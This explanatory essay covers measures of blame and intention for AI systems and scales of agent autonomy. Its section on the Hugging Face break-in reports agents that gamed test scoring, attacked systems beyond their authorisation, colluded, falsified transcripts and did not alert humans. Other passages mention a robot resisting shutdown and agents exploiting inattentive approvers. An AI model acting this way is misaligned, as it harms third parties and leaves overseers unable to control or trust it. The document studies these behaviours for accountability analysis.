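Suppose the cap costs the company 2 units more than releasing the feature without it, and N is 10. Blame is 0.20 × (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.16. With N at 100, it is 0.20 × 98 ÷ 100 = 0.196. Blame relative to this alternative cannot exceed 0.20, however large N is.

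When there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest of the figures calculated for each one. Suppose the company could also have dropped the rush feature, which would have cost 7 units more than releasing it uncapped and removed the risk entirely. For this alternative, δ is 0.30. With N at 10, blame for not dropping the feature is 0.30 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.09. This is lower than the 0.16 for leaving out the cap, so the company's blame is still 0.16. With N at 100, the figure is 0.30 × 93 ÷ 100 = 0.279. This is higher than the 0.196 for leaving out the cap, so the company's main fault is now that it released the feature at all. The switch happens at N = 17. The choice of N affects both how much the company is to blame and what it is to blame for.

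The blameworthiness formula differs from a well-known test for negligence, under which conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this test. The cap reduces the probability of a crash by 0.20. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 units, the cap prevents an expected loss of 20 for a burden of 2, so leaving it out is negligent. If a crash counts as a loss of only 5, the cap prevents an expected loss of 1, so leaving it out is not negligent. The blameworthiness formula has no separate term for the size of the loss, so it gives 0.16 for both a broken leg and a bruise unless the person using it adjusts N.

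A score of 0.16 on this measure does not mean that the company deserves 16% of the blame and others deserve the rest. The score depends on beliefs before the act, so it stays the same even if nobody crashes. Whether the company actually caused a crash is a separate question. Someone can also have a high score for doing the right thing. In the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The measure makes him fully blameworthy for the one death, although he didn't intend it and most people approve of his choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might prefer to call him "responsible".

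Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by the person's own preferences, which causes a problem when the person is malicious. If a company wanted riders in hospital, adding a cap would deprive it of something it valued, and counting that loss as a cost would reduce its blame. They leave the choice of which costs to include partly to the modeller, and a sensible modeller would exclude this one.

The formula also doesn't consider whether anyone had a duty to act. A stranger who noticed the dangerous deadlines and could have warned the riders without losing anything might score higher than the company. People seem to consider duty when they judge others. In the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory by Bertram Malle and colleagues, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and was able to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) turns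 these factors into yes-or-no questions for estimating legal fault in cases involving generative AI.

### When somebody else would have done it anyway

Because δ compares probabilities, it falls if the harm was likely whatever the person did. Suppose the dispatch company is 95% sure that, if it adds a cap, a rival will sell the same riders an uncapped dispatcher. The chance of a crash with the cap then rises from 0.10 to 0.29, so δ shrinks to 0.01 and blame falls from 0.16 to 0.008. The rival can make the same argument, and companies and governments racing to deploy AI could use it to reduce their blame to almost nothing.

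Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the problem with fishermen who together destroy a fishery. Each expects the others to overfish, so each has little blame. But the group could have saved the fishery, and its blame is close to 1. The paper leaves the question of how to divide the group's blame among its members for further research.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives a starker example. If every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, then δ is zero for each of them, and nobody is responsible for the death. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in a case with one killer, but argue that real people can seldom be certain that the harm would have happened anyway. However, a company that is 95% sure still escapes nearly all the blame.

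Beckers solves this by adding a second test for cases where two acts leave the harm equally likely. A person who causes the harm is then responsible if they could have chosen an act that made them less likely to be its cause. Each member of the firing squad could have refused to shoot, so each is responsible. Beckers puts this test second because avoiding a causal role is not always the better choice. In one of his examples, an assassin makes a bomb certain to explode, when it would otherwise have had a 60% chance. He is clearly responsible, even though the way the switches work means that this also makes his own choice *less* likely to be the cause.

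### The company that never looked

The measure has a more basic problem if we calculate it from a company's own beliefs. Suppose nobody at the dispatch company considered speeding, and everyone assumed that crashes were equally unlikely with or without a cap. Then δ is zero, and so is the company's blame. A company that suspected a problem could protect itself from blame by cancelling the tests that would reveal it.

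Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise the problem and give two examples. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone. A lazy doctor may prescribe a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with heart conditions. They argue that in both cases we should use the probabilities that the person *should* have had. Their formula accepts any probabilities, so we can put in the 0.30 and 0.10 that a careful company would have found, and blame returns to 0.16.

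Blame is worth calculating twice, once using the company's own beliefs and once using reasonable beliefs. If the company is substantially to blame given its own beliefs, it saw the danger and went ahead, which is recklessness or worse. If it is blameless given its own beliefs but not given reasonable ones, the fault is negligence. If it is blameless in both cases, the harm was an accident without fault. These matches are approximate, because the Code also requires that the risk be unjustifiable and the lapse gross.

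Whether a company's beliefs are reasonable depends on how much it should have investigated. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that developers have a duty to test AI agents extensively, since autonomous systems are harder to predict than other products. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", who must show the care of a prudent expert. It compares developers with a tugboat operator who failed to obtain the means of learning about a danger. A developer who ignores warning signs that the system already produces arguably has a weaker excuse than the operator.

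Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company should have known. Each way of finding out a fact gets a score between 0 and 1, and the score is higher if the method is quick and reliable:

**score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time needed ÷ reference time)**

Perrier treats a company as if it knew a fact when its best available method of checking scores above a threshold. Suppose the reference time is ten days, and the dispatch company could have compared its deadlines with the speed limits in one day, with a 5% error rate. The score is 0.95 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.86. If the check took thirty days, the score would be 0.95 ÷ 4, or about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.8, the company should have known in the first case but not in the second. The formula is useful because it makes ignorance harder to excuse as checking becomes faster. But a court would still have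 to choose the threshold and the reference time, which involves much the same judgement about what is reasonable.

Failing to check for harm can be more culpable than negligence. In one of Perrier's examples, a data scientist on a drug trial notices signs of a serious side effect, and her manager, afraid of losing approval for the drug, tells her not to run the simple test that would confirm it. Lawyers call this *wilful blindness*, and US courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. Under a similar rule in the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it to be false. Perrier also suggests that releasing a high-stakes AI system without any validation is evidence of recklessness, since the developer disregards the obvious risk of not knowing how well it works.

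A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the alleged degree of fault can change while the harm stays the same. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents' first complaint alleged that OpenAI had moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to compete with Google, and that the earlier deadline had "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before his death. The family's lawyers said this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME.

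"Intentional" is a broad word for what the lawyers describe. Their *News Alert* (2025) alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguards to increase user engagement. One lawyer told Harrison Dupré (*OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*) that the company acted "with full knowledge" that innocent people would die. If proved, that would be knowledge, the Code's second grade, rather than purpose, because greater engagement did not require anyone's death. The *First Amended Complaint* also keeps its negligence claims, which could succeed even if the family cannot prove what OpenAI knew.

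## Whether an AI system can itself intend harm

Some AI systems choose among actions and keep adjusting them until they get a result, which may be one that no person wanted. If the result is harmful, the harm is still an accident in the sense used here, because nobody involved aimed at it. It may be harder to stop than other accidents, though. Repairing a fault in a program usually ends the harm that the fault was causing, but a system that was pursuing the harmful result may find another way to reach it, as an arsonist strikes another match when the first goes out.

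### A counterfactual test of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention with the same causal models they use to measure blame. Roughly, they say an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. An agent here is any person or program that picks the action with the highest expected value, given its own beliefs and preferences.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. To Louis, Rufus's death is worth 100 units, Sibella's is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. If planting the bomb carries a 10% chance of jail, it is worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get the 100 units by doing nothing, so he would not plant the bomb. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be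 worth 0, so he would still plant it. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

This simple test breaks down when someone has more than one reason to act. Suppose each death is worth 50 units to Louis, so that planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, and Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test would clear him of intending either death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test outcomes in groups. An agent intends the outcomes in a group if

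**value of the chosen act ≤ value of the best alternative, with every outcome in the group fixed as the chosen act would have left it**

and no smaller part of the group meets this condition. With both deaths fixed, doing nothing is worth 100, which is more than 80, so Louis intends both. Requiring the smallest group keeps out side effects. When Louis cared only about the inheritance, Rufus's death met the condition by itself, so Sibella's did not count.

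Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both the money and the good impression. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only the good impression, because he would have had the money anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner usually compare an act with doing nothing, or with what other people expected.

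### The trolley and the loop

The bystander in the trolley case diverts the trolley away from five people and towards one man. If the one man were going to die whatever the bystander did, the bystander would still pull the lever to save the five. If the five were already safe, he would have no reason to pull it. He therefore intends to save the five but does not intend the one man's death.

In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people. Diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the man on the side track and stops. People typically find pulling the lever less permissible in this case.

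The test's answer here depends on how the model represents the man's death. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends the collision but not the death, because the collision is enough to stop the trolley. If the model has only a single variable for the man's death, and the death stops the trolley, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single variable appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

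This is the problem of closeness again. Whether the dispatch company's excuse about its rival's riders succeeds under the formula depends on whether the model treats their absence from work and their broken legs as separate variables. When the agent is a machine, an engineer or investigator usually chooses the variables, so two experts could test the same system and reach opposite conclusions without either miscalculating.

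### Intentions as reasons for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, if Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, she intends to make them grow.

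Ward and colleagues' definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's and keeps the rule about the smallest group, but it corrects a fault in how the older definition identifies the result an agent intends. The older definition picks the best result that the agent considers possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, because the intended result is the patient's survival, but it works badly for a program that recommends videos and earns a reward whenever the user watches. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest reward. Under the older definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, although it has no influence over whether the user falls asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only results that its own decision causes, according to its own model of the world. The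 program therefore intends the viewing it brings about by showing addictive videos, not the viewing during sleep.

An agent also intends the steps it needs to reach its goal. If a robot sets out to fetch coffee, it intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. It could skip any of these steps if the result of that step were already guaranteed. A system could therefore intend to do something harmful even though neither it nor its developer valued harm.

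Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition of intent, however certain those effects are. By their definition, the warehouse owner who wants the insurance money does not intend to ruin the stock next door, even if he is sure the smoke will ruin it. The definition corresponds roughly to "purposely" in the Model Penal Code, not "knowingly", and is much narrower than the one in the MIT scheme.

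### Inferring intentions from behaviour

A modern AI system acquires its goals in training, so nobody can read them from its code. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only behaviour. The experimenter watches what the system does, then changes the situation so that a particular outcome is guaranteed. If the system now behaves differently, the outcome was one of its reasons for acting as it did. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the system always does what is best for its goals, however the situation changes, and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

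They apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go there. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient reason. A second program, trained with coins in many different places, would have behaved much the same with the coin at the far end. But it stopped heading for the end when a coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

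Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin. The change in its advice is evidence that it intended him to get medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, kept giving them when the user said "apple", and stopped when the user said "banana". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

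One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. In that case it resembles a man who, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known what the instructions were for from the start, and the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The translation might then have been intentional.

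The behavioural test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the added sentence was supposed to fix an outcome but also gave GPT-4 new information or a new cue to refuse. Any test that rewords a prompt has this weakness. A more convincing test would use many wordings, including some that mentioned the explosive without implying that the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues present their few conversations as demonstrations and don't say how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

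### Measuring the evidence in a road collision

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it was trying to bring about an event, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. They study a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the car's view.

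They calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision under any reasonable way of driving, and the actual probability given how this car drives. They then compute

**intention quotient = (actual − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)**

A quotient near 1 means that the car drove almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian. The difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the car's choices could affect the risk. Suppose the safest driving would still hit the pedestrian 60% of the time, the most dangerous driving 80% of the time, and this car 75% of the time. The quotient is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. But the scope of agency is only 0.20, because a collision was likely however the car drove, so the high quotient is weak evidence of intent.

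That is roughly what happened in the simulation. The car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of 0.18, which was too small to support a conclusion. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then generated similar scenarios for three cars with different driving programs, varying how slippery the road was, how careful the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They required an average scope of agency of at least 0.5, and they counted an average quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

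| Driving program | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

Program A is the one for which the original collision was inconclusive. In real crashes, too, a single event may not reveal intention even when investigators know exactly what the car did, so they may need to run the same software in other situations.

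The method needs an accurate model of the car, the road and the pedestrian, which investigators often lack. It also doesn't account for what the car's software represented as true, which is why Cano Córdoba and colleagues speak only of evidence. Two programs that drive identically also get the same score, even if one is trying to hit pedestrians and the other ignores them to save time. Ward and colleagues' test could in principle distinguish them. If the collision were guaranteed however the car drove, only the program trying to hit pedestrians would lose its reason to drive that way.

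### Whether this is only a manner of speaking

Many researchers avoid saying that machines intend anything. Ward and colleagues cite computer scientist Murray Shanahan's warning against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. They also mention a team that defined lying by language models without referring to intent, because intention was "not clearly defined" for such models.

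On the sceptical view, words like "want" and "intend" are only useful for predicting what a machine will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. A chess player may correctly guess a program's next moves by treating it as if it wants to trap her bishop, without believing that it wants anything. That difference is especially easy to forget with language models, because they learned from text that people wrote. A model that writes "I want to help" may only be reproducing the way people explain themselves.

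The behavioural test gives sceptics some further support because it is very easy to pass. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may attribute intentions to any system that adapts its behaviour. By this test, a thermostat "intends" the room to be warm, because it leaves the heating off when something else keeps the room at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues reply that the word "intention" becomes more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as rationally pursuing a goal. They think GPT-4 fits that model well enough, since it adapts to a wide range of tasks, but concede that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models.

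The main reply to the sceptics is that the behavioural definition doesn't require inner experience. Under this definition, saying that a system intends an outcome is a claim about how it would behave if that outcome were guaranteed. The claim can be false, as it was for the CoinRun program that seemed to be pursuing the coin. A sceptic who prefers to say that a system acts *as if* it intended an outcome would make the same predictions and take the same precautions. The disagreement matters more for blame, because meeting this definition does not show that a system understands why a harm is wrong or that punishing it would be fair.

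### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left a long written record of their reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined this record in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

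OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove success. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, though they did not mean to set impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

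The agents on the board soon worked out how to generate their flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. Many therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to try to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

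Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the questions they would cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that the report discloses any removals important to their conclusions.

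The evidence has other weaknesses. Three people could not read all the material, so most of the analysis was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents made errors the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they did not catch it doing so. The attacking agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

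To study motives, the investigators had their AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. According to these labels, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Credentials or shared computing resources more generally interested 66, while 25 had been assigned work by another agent and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels in detail, and they warn that these two motives were often hard to separate.

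The agents often recognised that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join what it described as malicious activity, and another, on ethical grounds, avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued the attack. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

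Wijk and colleagues did not apply a formal test of intention, so this paragraph applies Ward and colleagues' definition to their findings. A typical agent whose main motive was to learn about the scorer would have had little reason to join the attack if it had been certain to get that information anyway, so it intended to get the information. It wanted the information as a means, since the information was useful only for passing the test or helping other agents to pass. An agent that also wanted solutions might still have had reason to join even if it was guaranteed the scorer information. It would have intended to get both, just as Louis intended both deaths when he stood to gain from each.

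By contrast, the damage to Hugging Face was at most foreseen, not intended. If the company had been certain to suffer the same damage anyway, a typical agent would still have lacked the information, and so would still have had a reason to attack. None of the motives the investigators listed was to harm Hugging Face. Many agents may not even have foreseen the damage, because an agent can know that an action is unauthorised without expecting it to cause damage.

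The loop case complicates this conclusion. Hugging Face was harmed in part because outsiders read its private data, and the agents hoped to learn about the scorer by reading that data. In a model with a single variable for both the reading and the loss of privacy, the agents intended that harm. The cost of repairing the systems is easier to separate from what the agents intended, because it did not help them.

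A little behavioural evidence supports this interpretation. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test programs. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection, although its transcript ended soon afterwards. A proper test would be to put the same agents in the same situation, give them the information about the scorer, and see whether they still attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and withheld it even from its own researchers. The definitions also give little guidance on groups. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions to future work, and some of the agents may have joined mainly because another agent gave them a job.

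Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. In terms of human intent, the break-in was therefore an accident, even though the agents deliberately gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI may still have been negligent, as California alleges in a lawsuit. Earlier agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June. OpenAI paused some evaluations after an outage on 4 July, worked on the security problem, and approved new experiments on 7 July.

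Identifying the agents' reasons also helps in choosing a remedy. Blocking their access to Hugging Face would have protected that company, but agents still seeking the information could have looked elsewhere. Telling them truthfully that nobody would check how they got their flags would have removed the main reason for the attack, though they would still have cheated on the test.

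## Levels of autonomy, from advice to independent action

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took many steps that nobody had approved, while the advice-only version of the hospital's dosing program could not give a patient anything without a nurse. Since the 1970s, researchers and engineers have used numbered scales to describe the levels of autonomy between these extremes. The scales measure different things, so two systems rated "level 3" on different scales may leave very different tasks to their users.

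### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles that people operate remotely. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a robot that would do such work alone, and they wanted some of the benefits of automation without one. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a shortened version:

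1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
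10. It decides and does everything, ignoring the human.

At levels 2 to 4, the system provides *decision support*, which means it informs or recommends while a human makes the final decision. The human is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upward.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for responsibility, because it reverses what happens if the human does nothing. If an emergency calls the nurse away from the screen, the patient gets no morphine at level 5 and the full dose at level 6. Between levels 7 and 9, the computer's power to act stays the same, and only the human's chance of hearing about the action shrinks. This also matters, because people can't correct an action they don't know about, but it is a different quantity from the one the lower levels measure.

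### Four functions

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the ten levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. One system can then score high on some functions and low on others. The hospital's equipment might get these rough ratings:

| | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
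| Dosing program that advises a nurse | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Ordinary pump that a nurse sets by hand | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Dosing program that controls a pump | High | High | High | High |

The advisory program scores low only on acting, because a nurse gives the injection. The ordinary pump doesn't work anything out, yet it can deliver a drug for hours with nobody in the room. Many people would call both devices "semi-automatic", although they fail in different ways. The program may recommend the wrong dose to a careful nurse, while the pump may deliver the right dose too fast.

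Separating the functions also helps to locate a fault. When the employee typed 132 kilograms, the error was in the information the program gathered. The faulty unit conversion was an error of analysis. In both cases the program then chose the correct dose for a man of 132 kilograms and the pump delivered it, so an investigator who considered only how independently the pump could act would miss the fault.

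### The driving levels

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) has a scale for cars, which runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road and step in whenever necessary |
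| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it can't continue | Nothing while the car is driving |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The important break is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, called *supervised automation*, the system acts by itself while a human watches and is expected to step in. At level 3, the car has to monitor the road, and the person may look away until it requests help. The law in some places follows this break. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman et al., 2025) describes British legislation that generally treats cars from level 3 upwards as able to drive themselves.

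A level 2 car and a level 3 car could make identical movements on the same motorway, but their manufacturers expect different things of the person in the driving seat. The SAE level therefore does not measure how well a car drives, and a poor level 3 system could be more dangerous than a good level 2 system with an attentive driver.

### When to act, ask or wait

A designer who picks a level of autonomy usually fixes the division of work in advance. In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the human or the system may take the next step, ask a question or hand over control, so the system's independence can change from moment to moment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for when such a system should act without being asked.

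LookOut was a Microsoft Research program that worked with the email and calendar software Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or arrange a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

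Acting has a benefit if the user wants it and a cost if they don't. The benefit is how much better off the user is than if the system had left a wanted task undone. The cost is how much worse off they are than if the system had left them alone. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the act, the system should act when *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × cost. That is the same as

**p > cost ÷ (cost + benefit)**

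If a wrong act does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. Opening a calendar might justify a low threshold because the user can close it with one click, but emailing a client to accept a meeting would need a higher one.

A system that can ask the user first should act unasked less often. Suppose a right act gains 10 units, a wrong act loses 10, and asking reduces the value by 2 because it annoys the user, whether or not they want the service. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, and the user always answers correctly, asking has an expected value of 10*p* − 2. This is better than waiting when *p* is above 0.2, and better than acting when *p* is below 0.8. The system should therefore wait below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and act unasked only above 0.8. If it couldn't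 ask, it should act whenever *p* is above 0.5.

If the wrong act caused a loss of 90 units instead of 10, the system should act unasked only above a probability of about 0.98, while the threshold for asking would still be 0.2. The range in which a system should consult someone therefore widens as the loss from a mistake grows, and it narrows as the loss from asking grows. In the original example, asking would never be better than both alternatives if the question caused a loss of 5 units or more.

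A system can also limit the harm from its mistakes by doing less. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help when a system is uncertain, since a small, correct step saves the user from undoing a more ambitious mistake.

The rule has two weaknesses as a safeguard against harm. It uses the system's own estimate of *p*, so an overconfident system will act when it should have asked. If its estimates of 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 gives little protection. The rule also counts only what an act is worth to the user. When a fraudster asks an agent to send a thousand fake invoices, the agent can be almost certain that he wants them sent, so the rule would let it send them. To prevent this, whoever sets the costs would have to include the harm to the recipients.

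### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent might do the reading while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.

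At level 3 the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent now leads the work and asks the user for advice, for instance on which literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs permission, such as at a login screen. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's activity and has no control except an emergency off switch.

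Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent contacts both. A level 3 agent might ask a consultant what they want from the final report, while a level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed format and asks an approver to confirm it. Confirming a ready-made choice shapes the result less than answering an open question, even if the user could have stopped it in both cases. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and consent to anything. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually getting approval for riskier actions.

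Users may not know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Such people would in practice be observers, even if a developer called them collaborators.

The "user" in this scheme can also be another AI system. An agent that consults a second agent before every step therefore has little autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, even if no person sees the steps. When deciding which humans are responsible, it makes more sense to treat the two agents as one highly autonomous system.

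Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increase the user's involvement until it succeeded often enough. But one agent may need help because its developer made it wait for approval, and another because it isn't good at the task. The test would give both the same level, even though the scheme is meant to separate autonomy from capability.

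### Capability, permission and reversibility

Zheng and colleagues avoid that confusion by using two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what an organisation allows it to do. The capability scale runs from C1, a tool that recognises patterns when someone calls on it, to C5, a system that could run an entire factory or supply chain.

On the permission scale, an A1 agent may perform a single task at a person's command, and an A2 agent may give advice. An A3 agent may carry out a series of steps under supervision. At A4, people set the agent's goals and limits but don't approve each step, and at A5 they set only general policies. Zheng and colleagues summarise the human's part as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

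The capability level caps the permission level, so a C3 agent cannot go above A3. Reviewers then consider whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, lower the permission level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to a data-engineering agent already in use. They rated it as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower permission level. They expect most real agents to stay between A1 and A3.

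As the permission level rises, the decisions that lead to a failure tend to come earlier. At A1, the person who gave the command can usually correct an error directly. At A4, failures more often come from the goals and limits that people wrote beforehand, and at A5 from the way the organisation delegated its authority. An investigator may therefore need to question people who were not working on the day of the accident.

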